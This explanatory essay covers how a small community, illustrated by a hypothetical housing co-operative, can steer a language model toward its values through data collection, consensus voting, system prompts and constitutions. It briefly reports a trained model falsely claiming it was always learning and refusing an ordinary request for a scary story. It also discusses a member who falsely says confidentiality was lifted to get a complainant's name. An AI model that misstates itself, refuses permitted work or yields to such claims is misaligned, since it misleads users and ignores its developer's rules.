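# How much data a small community needs to steer a language model toward its values

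## What it means to steer a model toward a community's values

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly picking a likely continuation of what came before. Steering a model toward a community's values means changing its answers to agree with the community's views about what is right, on questions where it has such views. A community here is a group of tens to a few thousand people with shared norms and some internal disagreement, such as a congregation, an online forum, or an advocacy group. Its value specification is whatever it gives the model to express its values, such as rules, verdicts on past cases, sample answers, or documents.

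Most research on the values of language models has focused on either a single standard for everyone or a separate model for each person. Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, write that the first tends to override minority norms, while the second is expensive and has too little data. They propose the community as a middle ground, since members agree with one another more than strangers do and can pool their judgements.

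A hypothetical housing co-operative has 400 members, two pages of rules and 300 labelled cases. Each case pairs a situation or a draft answer with the members' verdict on it. The cases concern disputes between neighbours, privacy and rent arrears. In one, a member asks who complained about the noise from her flat, and the verdict is to withhold the name and offer mediation. In another, a member two months behind with the rent asks what happens next, and the verdict is to offer a payment plan before mentioning formal notice. The co-operative wants an assistant that answers such questions the way its members would want. It uses 200 of the cases for steering and holds out 100 for testing. It keeps the held-out cases out of all prompts and training runs, because a model can repeat a verdict it has already seen and still get the next case wrong.

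### The defaults a model arrives with

Developers make an assistant in two phases, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next stretch of text in a large collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting a forum argument well requires some representation of the people arguing, including their goals and manners. They call these simulated characters personas. In post-training, developers feed the model dialogues and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the replies of one character, the Assistant, better fit their preferences. In the researchers' account, post-training selects and refines a character from those the model already learned to simulate in pretraining. They are unsure how complete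 this account is.

Some evidence from inside the models suggests that an assistant's character draws on what the model learned in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted the internal directions that correspond to character traits from early pretraining checkpoints. Adding these directions to the finished assistant still changed how strongly it showed the traits. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) argues that if the Assistant is a patchwork of many speakers, it may have inherited values that nobody intended.

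Post-training nonetheless strongly affects the positions a model takes. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same small pretrained model, Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, separately on two public collections of sample dialogues and tested it during training with 550 value-laden questions. Neither collection was assembled to teach a view on immigration. Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with an earlier chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38 within the first tenth of the run. Training on Alpaca, a machine-written set of everyday tasks, left neutrality almost unchanged and raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

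So the housing co-operative starts with a model that already has a way of handling neighbours' quarrels, and can only adjust it. Companies that develop models say openly how far. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's public description of how its models should behave, separates hard rules from defaults, which it calls "overridable starting points". Neither users nor developers can override the hard rules, which mostly forbid help with serious harm. Hints in the context can change the defaults for tone and format, but only an explicit instruction can override those for truthfulness and objectivity. OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec around five values in October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the two versions line by line and found the new one similar in philosophy and in practice.

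Even where a developer permits a change, some defaults shift more easily than others. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) gave six models written principles to follow, then asked whether the models would make certain statements, such as that they enjoy confrontations. They scored each model by how far it moved from its starting point, on a scale where 1 is the whole distance between the two extremes of a trait. A single principle moved Llama 3 8B by an average of 0.22 toward a trait and 0.56 away from it. The models are old and small, and the more capable ones moved further on fewer principles. Saying yes or no to a self-description is also a different task from answering a tenant. Still, the unevenness affects how much data a community needs. If the co-operative's model already agrees with the members on 62 of the 100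 held-out cases before any steering, the value specification has to change the model's answers on the other 38, and those may be the cases where the default is hardest to shift.

### Two places where steering can act

A community can put its value specification in the model's prompt or use it to change the model's weights. Developers used both methods to build the first assistants. Marks and colleagues recall that in 2021 researchers made a rudimentary assistant from a purely pretrained model by placing fourteen sample conversations before each request. Developers later trained the helpful behaviour into the weights.

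Four methods steer a model through the text it is given. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation. A constitution, which is a written list of principles, can be placed there too. Few-shot prompting adds a handful of labelled cases or sample answers to the prompt. Retrieval searches a store of rules and past cases for each new question and adds the closest matches to the prompt, so a question about noise brings up the noise cases but not the arrears cases.

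Other methods change the base model, which is the existing model the community starts from. Fine-tuning continues training that model on the community's own examples. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, trains a small add-on to the weights and leaves the original weights fixed. A community can also train on examples that a model produces or grades using a constitution, or on synthetic documents, which are training texts that a model writes from a short statement of values.

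A steering vector is a direction that engineers add to the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while it computes an answer. It is hard to classify because it adds no text and leaves the stored weights unchanged. *Why Steering Works* (2026) classifies it by the part of a layer's calculation it changes. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a constant b, the bias. LoRA changes W, while a steering vector changes only b. Steering therefore belongs with fine-tuning, as a method that works inside the model, and a community needs access to the model's internals to use it.

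For a small group, the choice between prompting and fine-tuning often depends on what access it has to the model. Anyone on a co-operative's committee can read a system prompt and correct it the same afternoon. Changing the weights requires a downloadable model or a provider's training service, and no member can check the result by reading it. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) also object that fine-tuning is static while people's values and preferences change. Using a variant of the Wizard-Vicuna model, they showed that naming the target values in a prompt was enough to make those values more present in the replies. This does not establish whether the model would decide hard cases as a given group would.

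### Measuring whether it worked

Studies in this field measure at least three abilities that are easy to confuse. A model may recognise what a community values, which *VASTU* (2026) tests using online communities. It may answer in line with those values, or it may only sound like the members. Lin and Wei's results show how much a model's performance can differ between these abilities. Using posts from 6,919 Reddit communities, they asked 17 models from 2024 and 2025 to pick the reply that a given community had preferred, from four options on average, and separately to write a reply in keeping with the community. DeepSeek-V3 picked the preferred reply most often, 40 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. Three other models judged DeepSeek-R1's written replies the best by a wide margin, but it picked the preferred reply only 32 percent of the time. The low scores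 partly reflect the use of upvotes to measure communities' preferences, since a joke can get more upvotes than a sound answer.

The second ability is the one that matters to the co-operative. It is measured by the adherence rate, which is the share of held-out cases on which the model's answer matches the community's verdict. Sample efficiency is the gain in adherence per example the community supplies. Suppose the co-operative's model goes from 62 matches to 74 with 20 cases, and to 80 with all 200. The first 20 cases added 0.6 matches each, and the remaining 180 added about 0.03 each. Durability is how well adherence holds up over long conversations, after further training, and when a newer base model replaces the old one.

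Members need more than a high adherence rate to rely on an assistant. If it follows their values in 90 of 100 test cases, the ten misses may be scattered across all topics, or they may include every privacy case, which would mean the assistant tells people who complained about them. A higher average can also hide new errors. A rise from 62 to 80 could mean that steering corrected 18 cases and caused no errors, or that it corrected 30 and caused errors in 12 that the unsteered model had right.

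Research on steering vectors often counts such losses. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports both the average effect and the fraction of test items that the vector pushes the wrong way. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of the prompts showed no meaningful shift at ordinary steering strengths. A much stronger push shifted nearly all of them, but the replies were often incoherent or off topic. A community that uses only a system prompt can make the same item-by-item comparison with the unsteered model.

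The model may also face topics that the community's examples don't cover. Three hundred past cases may contain nothing about doorbell cameras, and OpenAI, whose own effort is far larger, concedes that no training process covers the long tail of real situations. Pretraining is less likely to fill these gaps for small groups. Lin and Wei found that accuracy dropped for communities with few subscribers, and a co-operative of 400 has probably left almost no trace in any pretraining collection. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also found that steering gets steadily worse as the goal becomes more specific, and a community may want something as specific as "offer a payment plan before mentioning formal notice".

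Users may also put pressure on the model. A member in arrears may plead, insist that the committee has already agreed, or argue for twenty messages. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) includes this kind of stress in its definition of successful steering. A method passes only if, at one fixed setting, it works on ordinary inputs, keeps the model's general abilities acceptably intact and still works under stress. The fixed setting is realistic, since nobody at the co-operative will retune the model between callers. A hundred calmly worded held-out cases don't test how the model responds to pressure, and even for calm requests they measure the adherence rate only to within several percentage points.

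### Why examples are not a uniform currency

The number of examples a community needs depends on the kind of example, because kinds differ in what they contain and how long they take to produce. The table lists five units of data the co-operative might produce. A demonstration is a question paired with an answer the community would want. A preference pair is two answers to the same question, with the preferred one marked. Tokens are the word fragments in which models process text, and 2,500 of them make roughly 1,900 English words. The times are assumptions, except the figure for preference pairs.

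| Unit | In the co-operative | What it settles | Members' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | "Complaints are confidential" | A whole class of cases, with unclear edges | A meeting or more |
| Labelled case | The noise complaint and its verdict | One outcome on one set of facts | Minutes, if the decision is on file |
| Preference pair | Two draft replies about arrears, the better one marked | Which reply is better, without the reason | 10 seconds to 5 minutes |
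| Demonstration | A 200-word reply to the member in arrears | Content, order and tone of one answer | About half an hour |
| Synthetic document | A 2,500-token guide to complaints, written by a model | Little that the original statement of values did not | A few minutes' checking |

A bare yes-or-no verdict or a choice between two replies carries at most one bit of information. A 200-word answer reflects dozens of decisions about what to say first and what to leave out, but it doesn't show which of them the members care about. Rules and cases make up for each other's weaknesses. OpenAI compares them to a written constitution and case law, because a constitution cannot cover every situation and rulings have to fill the gaps. The synthetic document is by far the longest item in the table, but it contains the least new judgement. A thousand of them generated from the same page of values contain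 only that one page from the members, plus a lot of guesswork by the model that wrote them.

A preference pair teaches a model through the difference between its two answers. Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary preference training hardly changed the stances a model had picked up earlier, which they attributed to the preferred and rejected answers mostly expressing the same values. Training on pairs with clearly contrasting values did shift the model. If both of the co-operative's draft replies withhold the complainant's name and one is more courteous, marking that one as preferred teaches the model to be courteous.

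The table's time for preference pairs comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project in which fewer than twenty trained annotators judged pairs at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. At those annotators' pace, the co-operative's members would take 1.5 to 42 hours to judge 500 pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also found that adding 12 million unchecked pairs to its initial set brought almost no improvement.

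Two studies roughly compare how useful demonstrations and preference pairs are as training data. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, ran over a thousand fine-tuning experiments on models under 10 billion parameters and found that, below 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations beat any mixture with preference pairs. With more data, it helped to include a growing share of pairs. Their tasks were summarising, general helpfulness, following instructions and school mathematics, so the result only hints at what would work for values. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, used fewer than ten demonstrations from one person. Their method assumes that the person's own text is better than anything the model writes for the same request, so each demonstration can form a preference pair with every draft the model generates.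 For an individual, they found this about ten times as sample-efficient as asking for preferences directly. But their model mostly learned to write emails and articles the way one author does, which is closer to sounding like someone than to deciding as a group would.

A community can also convert the same material from one unit of data to another, but this can take a lot of work. The co-operative's 200 steering cases already exist as verdicts and need no further work from members in that form. Writing a 200-word answer for each would take about 100 hours.

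## Collecting a community's rules, judgements and example answers

The housing co-operative has two pages of rules and a file of verdicts, but a committee may have written both years ago, and the 400 members may not agree with either. Before steering a model, a community has to find out what its members think. Members can propose rules, vote on them, judge cases and write sample answers. Somebody then has to edit the results into a value specification, and some members' views can be lost at any of these steps.

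### From proposals to a constitution

*Community Models*, an open-source framework from the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, is designed to take any group through this process. Members start on Polis, a website for large-scale deliberation. Each can propose principles, such as that the AI should respect local customs, and agree, disagree or pass on other members' principles. Software then sorts members into opinion groups by how they voted. A principle enters the constitution only if it has high support in every group, by a measure called group-aware consensus. When in use, the model checks each draft answer against the constitution before replying.

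The project describes three of the groups that tried this. Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy wanted a model fluent in Sinhala, Tamil and English that could explain what AI policy means for different parts of their society. Their constitution emphasised knowledge of local government, data protection in line with Sri Lankan law, and local examples for technical ideas. Nigerian digital influencers wanted help with privacy, misinformation and cultural respect. They asked for a model that flagged ethical red lines and recommended local solutions before outside ones.

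The third group, the Second Life Project, consists of people returning from long imprisonment. They wanted somewhere safe to ask questions, because the therapists available to them work for parole departments and can pass conversations on to parole agents. In their constitution, they told the model to consider the psychological after-effects of prison and always to recommend a lawyer before a parole officer.

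All three groups finished a constitution and received a working model, but many participants then made little use of the model. The Collective Intelligence Project's explanation is that anyone who wants a personal chatbot to behave differently can just tell it to. It now thinks collective rules are most useful for systems that no individual can adjust, such as a hospital's triage software or a school district's AI tutors. The co-operative's assistant could be either kind. A member can ask any chatbot how to deal with a noisy neighbour, but if the committee uses the assistant to answer enquiries about arrears, no member can change its instructions alone. The project did not report how often the three models' answers matched members' verdicts, so its results cover only the process and how much people used the models.

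### How group-aware consensus counts votes

Polis finds opinion groups from the votes alone, without asking who anyone is. It fills the gaps in the table of votes with each statement's average, places people who vote alike near each other on a two-dimensional map, and divides the map into clusters. In the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, the nonprofit behind Polis explains how it then scores a statement. For each group, the software estimates the probability that a random member agrees, and it multiplies these estimates together:

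GAC(s) = product over all groups g of (A_g + 1) / (V_g + 2)

A_g is the number of people in group g who agreed with statement s, and V_g is the number who voted on it. Adding 1 to A_g and 2 to V_g smooths the estimate. A group with no votes gets an estimate of one half, and a group where two people voted and both agreed gets three quarters.

Suppose 330 members of the co-operative vote, and Polis finds a group of 300 and a group of 30 who mostly favour leniency over rent. Two proposals about members in arrears get these votes:

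| Proposal | Agree, group of 300 | Agree, group of 30 | Agree, all voters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind them that they could lose their homes | 294 (98%) | 6 (20%) | 300 | 295/302 × 7/32 = 0.21 |
| Offer a payment plan before mentioning formal notice | 270 (90%) | 24 (80%) | 294 | 271/302 × 25/32 = 0.70 |

The reminder would win a simple vote by 300 to 294, but it loses heavily under group-aware consensus because most of the smaller group opposes it.

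This protection depends on how the software draws the groups. If Polis had split the members into two groups of 165 over noise, with support for both proposals equal in each half, the same votes would give the reminder 0.82 and the payment plan 0.79, and the lenient members would have no veto. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises a related objection to *Collective Constitutional AI*, an earlier experiment that used the same measure. It argues that the experiment's process was still a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants chose would govern. The formula weakens that objection for minorities that vote together on many questions, but it gives little protection to people who dissent on only one.

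Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, criticise the reliance on a single division into groups and show that it can go badly wrong. They applied the Polis method to votes from the 2007 French presidential election in which people could approve several candidates. It ranked François Bayrou, a centrist with 47 percent approval, eleventh out of twelve. Two alternative measures ranked him first. For every other candidate, these measures divide the voters into those who approved that candidate and those who did not, then average the results over all the divisions.

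Missing votes make the problem worse. When Blair and colleagues hid more than half of the French votes, the ranking by group-aware consensus differed noticeably from the ranking on the full data, while the rankings by the alternatives changed little. In the public Polis datasets they examined, the median conversation had only 15.5 percent of the possible votes. A small community can largely avoid missing votes. If the co-operative cuts its proposals to 60, it can ask every member to vote on all of them in one sitting, which isn't possible in a national poll with hundreds of statements.

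A small community should also be careful about copying someone else's cut-off. If 90 percent of every group agrees with a statement, it scores about 0.81 with two groups and 0.73 with three. Smoothing also lowers scores when groups are tiny. With five voters in each of two groups, a unanimous statement scores 0.73, and one dissenter lowers that to 0.61.

### The national trial of 2023

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the larger experiment, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to represent the population by age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had already read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data. They supplied 21 statements to start the discussion. Participants contributed 1,127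 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that no constitution could fulfil, such as that the AI should report crimes. This left 275 statements, in which Polis found two opinion groups. The researchers had no theory of how much consensus is enough. They went down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, so that they could compare the two fairly. The resulting cut-off was a score of 0.723, compared with a median of 0.70, so the co-operative's payment plan would just have missed it. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, which produced 75 principles. Participants had cast roughly 14 percent of the possible votes on the 275 statements. That is within the range where Blair and colleagues found the ranking unreliable, although each participant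 voted on far more items than a French voter with twelve candidates could.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. Both had the same design as Claude Instant 1.2, a small commercial model from 2023. The models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 percent) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 percent), and human raters found them about equally helpful. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. Disability, which only the public's constitution mentions, was among the dimensions with the largest improvements.

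The researchers acknowledge that none of these tests measured adherence. Answering in line with a community's values also differs from sounding like its members. On questions from opinion surveys, the public's model gave answers 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model declined to give an opinion more often. The participants had asked for impartiality, so a model that sounded less like them may have been doing what they wanted.

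### How many members, and how many situations

The trial's figure of 1,002 is the number of people who voted, and they voted only on general statements, not on situations. Reports of such projects often give one number as the sample size, but a community needs to know both how many members it asked and how many situations they covered. The co-operative could collect 900 judgements by asking 300 members to judge the same 3 cases, or by asking 3 members to each judge the same 300 cases. The first option would show precisely what the membership thinks about three disputes, but nothing about other issues, such as doorbell cameras. The second would cover most of the situations the assistant will face, but would reflect only three people's views.

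A project can cover many situations but involve few of a community's members. In *Botender*, Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2025) gave six communities on the chat platform Discord a tool for writing and testing instructions for a shared bot. In five days, 31 participants saved 800 test cases. The largest community, a student organisation, had 429 members, but only 6 took part. Participants rated how well the bot reflected their community's needs and norms at 6.1 out of 7, but members who had no part in designing it gave no ratings.

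Research on human labelling does not settle whether a community should first add more cases or more judges per case, because studies have different aims. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result that, with a large enough budget and under particular assumptions about two-way comparisons, labelling more items can be better than labelling the same ones again. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) gives a reason to add judges: raters carry their habits from item to item, so five strict people judging 300 cases would skew all 300 results toward strictness. When the analysis took this into account, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. Those figures are for reliably detecting differences between AI systems, and a co-operative with 300 cases could hardly find 100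 judges for each. It can still rotate its judges so that the same five people don't judge every case.

*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more people to the items likely to divide opinion and fewer to the rest. The co-operative could start with five judges for each of its 300 cases, or 1,500 judgements. If 100 cases produce a split vote, adding 15 judges to each of those brings the total to 3,000, compared with 6,000 for twenty judges on every case. Five judges will all agree by chance on about one in sixteen of the cases that divide the members evenly, and those cases would not get extra judges. With three judges, it would be one in four. The same paper found that models often underestimate disagreement on the items where people's views are most opposed, so letting a model guess which cases are divisive would be quicker but could miss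 some of them.

### What disagreement does to a label

A labelled case normally records the verdict but not how close the vote was. Suppose 55 percent of members would withhold a complainant's name and the rest would reveal it. A panel of seven members drawn at random will vote to reveal it about 39 percent of the time. If 90 percent would withhold the name, a panel will vote to reveal it only about 3 times in 1,000, but a vote to withhold is recorded the same way in both cases.

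Close cases among the steering cases can teach the model to reach opposite judgements on similar facts. Among the held-out cases, they lower the adherence rate regardless of the model's quality, because a panel's majority can differ from the majority of members. If 20 of the co-operative's 100 held-out cases are as close as 55 to 45 and panels of seven judged them, an assistant that always gave the answer most members favour would still disagree with the panel on about eight of them.

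Some of this disagreement has nothing to do with values. A member may have misread the case, or the description may leave out a fact that matters, such as whether the complainant agreed to be named. Rewriting the case and asking again can remove these disagreements. Any that remain may be real differences of opinion, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* cites earlier work showing that such variation is not necessarily noise to be removed.

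The majority verdict is the right label when the assistant has to do one thing, such as reveal a name or withhold it, and the co-operative's own procedures let the majority decide. The spread of views is better when the assistant has a third option, such as telling a member that opinion is divided and the committee decides each case. The spread also matters when the split is between recognisable groups, for instance if parents of young children and people who work nights disagree about morning noise. With only a majority label, the assistant would side with the larger group every time. Recording "12 to 9" takes no more effort than recording "withhold", and anyone can work out the majority from it later.

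Keeping the votes doesn't guarantee that a model will represent the minority well. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) tested models designed to predict each person's judgements instead of an average. The more a person disagreed with everyone else, the less accurately the models predicted their judgements. Error rose by about 0.025 on a normalised scale for each standard deviation of disagreement, a small effect that appeared across the datasets.

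### Whether principles hide disagreement

One objection to constitutions is that members agree on the principles because they are abstract. In the co-operative, 97 percent of members might vote for "Complaints are confidential". If someone then complains that a dog bit a child, and the dog's owner asks who complained, the members might split evenly on whether to tell the owner.

Both projects concede much of this. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation among their participants and saw this as a hopeful sign, but they accept that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. The Collective Intelligence Project found that people often offered abstract values before concrete needs, and that it was much harder to say what "be fair" would look like in an AI's answers.

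The models that Huang and colleagues trained show how a principle can lead to answers that its supporters may not have wanted. The public's constitution includes an instruction to choose the "least scary" response. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on that constitution declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. Another of the public's principles favours responses that indicate learning from mistakes, and the public's model falsely claimed that it was learning all the time. Participants who wanted a friendly, self-improving assistant could easily have voted for both principles without wanting either answer. They could not object to the answers because nobody showed them any.

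Abstract statements do sometimes expose a conflict. Participants were split on whether the AI should put the common good before individual rights, and also on the opposite priority, and neither statement reached the constitution. A constitution built by consensus leaves out the questions that divide people, so the model handles those questions according to its defaults. The process also did not settle what to do when two accepted principles conflict. In the co-operative, members could easily approve both "protect privacy" and "be open with members", but most difficult complaints would involve both principles.

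Considering specific cases may reveal such conflicts earlier. With the tool described in *PolicyCraft* (2024), members first discuss and vote on whether particular actions should be allowed, whatever the current policy says, and then revise the policy. The software in *Botender* generates awkward situations and shows how the bot would respond to each. In a comparison involving 90 people, these situations scored 3.9 for how likely they were to divide opinion, against 3.2 for ordinary test cases. In the Discord trial, 59 percent of edits to the bot's instructions responded to specific cases and 37 percent to general issues. Participants mostly agreed (5.45 out of 7) that the cases revealed differences of opinion, for example about whether the bot should be direct or playful.

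This evidence supports the objection only indirectly, because Kuo and colleagues compared awkward cases with ordinary ones, not cases with principles. Many of their bots also did only minor tasks, such as posting an animated image when someone said something suspicious. A more direct test would be to have the same members vote on a principle and then on ten cases that fall under it. The co-operative could do that in an evening, and any principle whose cases divide the members needs rewriting before it goes into the constitution.

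It also matters how specific the new wording is. *C3AI* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which training on a few general principles produced fairly harmless assistants, while training on specific principles gave better control over finer details of behaviour.

### Starting from failures

The Collective Intelligence Project now advises communities to begin with specific situations that existing models handle badly. The Second Life Project had already done some of this. According to the *Community Model Library*, which collects the published models and their aims, the group tested Claude and ChatGPT by asking how to rebuild a life in San Francisco after a life sentence, and what to do about a drink-driving charge while on life parole. Both gave boilerplate similar to the parole department's own advice. The same entry includes the rule about contacting a lawyer before the parole officer.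 That rule is much more specific than "be respectful", and the Collective Intelligence Project thinks a panel of outside experts would probably have missed it.

The co-operative can search for failures more systematically, because it has verdicts to compare answers with. It would ask the unsteered model the questions from its 200 steering cases and mark each answer. If the model gets 62 percent right, about 76 answers will be wrong, and members can concentrate on those. Some will show that a rule is missing, and others that the rule exists but the model doesn't apply it as members would. The co-operative should also keep some cases the model got right, to catch new errors.

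Failures are also good cases to write example answers for. Writing 76 answers would take 38 hours instead of 100. Members should agree on the verdict before anyone starts writing, because good writing can lead them to approve a decision they would have rejected if it were stated in one line. Several people should share the writing, because the model may learn to sound like the secretary if the secretary writes all 76.

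## System prompts and written constitutions

Once the co-operative's committee has edited the rules, the quickest way to use them is to put them in a system prompt.

### How rules in a prompt affect an answer

A chat model reads a single sequence of tokens, which starts with any instructions from the model's provider, followed by the co-operative's rules and then the conversation with the member. The model uses the whole sequence to work out each next word of its reply, and no separate program checks the reply against the rules. A rule such as "Complaints are confidential" only makes some replies more likely, such as an offer of mediation, and others less likely, such as one that names the neighbour. The model does not retain the rules between replies, so the software has to supply them each time.

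The software also labels each message with its sender, and developers train their models to give some senders priority. OpenAI ranks instructions at five levels. Mowshowitz found this ranking fundamentally unchanged in the Model Spec of October 2026, so the definitions in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) still explain how it works:

| Level | Who gives the instruction | Who can override it | Example |
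|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Model Spec | Nobody | No help with serious violence |
| System | OpenAI | Only OpenAI | Different rules for younger users |
| Developer | Whoever builds the assistant | OpenAI | "Withhold the names of people who complain" |
| User | The person asking | OpenAI and the developer | "Tell me who complained" |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a weak default | Anyone, even by implication | No swearing |

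Despite its name, the co-operative's system prompt has developer authority, because OpenAI keeps the system level for itself. The co-operative gets developer authority only if it builds its assistant through OpenAI's programming interface or a similar service. If a member pastes the same rules into an ordinary chat, the rules have only a user's authority, and that member can cancel them later in the conversation.

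Suppose a member writes that the committee has lifted confidentiality, and asks again who complained about her. Under the Model Spec, the model should gather every instruction that might apply, then discard any that conflict with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-level one, or that a later message at the same level replaces. The member's statement is a user message, so it cannot cancel a developer-level rule even if it is true, and the committee would have to change the prompt.

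Quoted text and documents that the model looks up with a tool have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. A committee that keeps its rules in a separate file should therefore state in the prompt that the model must follow that file.

The ranking doesn't resolve conflicts between two of the co-operative's own rules. "Protect privacy" and "be open with members" have the same rank and appear in the same message, so neither overrides the other. Unless the committee writes down which one prevails and when, the choice is left to the model.

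### When a rule meets the model's defaults

A community's rule should normally override a default. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the October 2026 version of the rulebook keeps most of the company's rules as defaults. OpenAI explains that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society would mean judging morality for everyone.

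The provider's firm limits still apply, and a community may run into them unexpectedly. Mowshowitz notes that the October 2026 version puts more emphasis, at the root level, on preventing the exposure of private personal information. If the co-operative's members had voted to name everyone who complains, the assistant might refuse however the committee worded the rule.

OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations that their instructions don't address. But in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting its own judgement, and it applies the same approach to developers' instructions. A community can reduce the guesswork by including the reasons for its rules. For example, if a dog has bitten a child,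 "Complaints are confidential, so that nobody fears reprisals" helps the model decide how to apply the rule more than "Complaints are confidential" does.

This is how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but the company says they "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Other developers' models may resolve the same conflict differently. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character. A model that the co-operative downloads and runs itself gets no instructions from a provider, but it still has the defaults it learned in training.

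### Drafting, checking and revising

The simplest method is to have the model read the rules and answer once. A more thorough method is to have it draft an answer, compare the draft with the constitution, and rewrite whatever conflicts. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* includes a check of this kind. Developers also use this process to produce training data, so that a model learns to give the revised answer straight away.

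The extra steps multiply the number of tokens the model processes. The co-operative's two pages of rules are about 1,000 words, or roughly 1,300 tokens. The table is based on a 100-token question, a 260-token answer and a 150-token written criticism. When the model checks 20 rules separately, it produces 20 tokens per check.

| Arrangement | Model calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
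| Answer once with the rules in the prompt | 1 | 1,400 | 260 |
| Draft, check against all the rules, revise | 3 | 4,870 | 670 |
| Draft, check each of 20 rules separately, revise | 22 | 11,960 | 920 |

The three-call loop processes 3.3 times as many tokens as a single answer, and separate checks raise that to almost eight times. At 100 questions a week, even the version with separate checks uses only about 1.3 million tokens. Members may mind the delay more, because they see none of the final answer until the model has finished the draft and the checks. The software can save a call by stopping when the check finds nothing wrong.

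The loop should help most when the model can apply a rule but failed to do so in its draft. If a draft mentions formal notice in its first line and a payment plan in its third, a check against the co-operative's rule about arrears can easily catch the wrong order. The loop will probably help less with a rule such as "be respectful", because the model checks the draft with the same interpretation of respect that it used to write it. A check can also enforce a badly worded rule more strictly. In the trial by Huang and colleagues, checking drafts against the "least scary" principle is unlikely to have produced the scary story. The co-operative can compare drafts with final answers on its steering cases and count how many verdicts the revision corrected and how many it made worse.

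### Do the principles matter, or would any list do?

*Encoding Values* (Balaji, Nema and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reading any list of solemn principles would make a model write more carefully. It used seven constitutions of ten principles each, matched in length. Five each expressed a moral outlook: intersectional feminism, ecological justice, Ubuntu (a southern African ethic of interdependence), Indigenous sovereignty and universal human rights. One was neutral, and one was a placebo made from random adjectives.

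The researchers put 100 questions to four models under each constitution, which gave 2,800 answers. The questions covered everyday advice, policy, moral dilemmas and rewriting tasks. The models were GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen 3 235B, all from 2024 or 2025. The moral constitutions consistently brought the answers closer to the intended outlook and improved their judged quality, while the placebo did neither. The moral constitutions also did not make the answers more toxic. The effects appeared in all four models and were strongest on morally charged tasks.

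So the effect depends on the content of the principles, not only on the constitution's length and format. But the experiment doesn't show that the models made the decisions that, say, Indigenous communities would have made. Two of its four measures were how close an answer was in meaning to texts from the tradition and how many of the tradition's characteristic words it contained. A model can do well on both by sounding like the community's members. The other two measures were toxicity and another model's rating of authenticity, helpfulness and safety.

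Wording may also matter when the content stays the same. *Encoding Values* did not test this, but *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) did, by rewriting short statements of values as rules, desired outcomes or virtues. Agents given any of the rewritten "openness" statements still scored higher on average than agents given no values. Their scores were about 2 percent lower than with the original statement when it was rewritten as rules or outcomes, and 1 percent lower when it was rewritten as virtues, though the 1 percent difference could be chance. The rewritten statements were all longer than the originals, so length may explain some of the loss. Building software is also very different from answering a tenant, so the result mainly suggests that a committee should test a new wording before assuming it has the same effect on the model.

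### When a constitution backfires

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the substance of answers in *MedConstBench*. They gave ten downloadable models 400 clinical dilemmas, both without a constitution and with each of three: the American Medical Association's principles for doctors, the World Health Organization's guidance on AI in health, and a short safety prompt based on "first, do no harm". The nine other models scored each answer from 0 to 2 on each of four criteria: respecting the patient's choices, avoiding harm, doing good and being fair. These panels agreed with human raters substantially better than a single model did.

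The constitutions had the most effect where the models scored lowest without one. Scores for doing good averaged 1.89 without a constitution and barely changed under any of the three. Fairness scores averaged 1.36 without a constitution and rose to 1.53 with the WHO's guidance.

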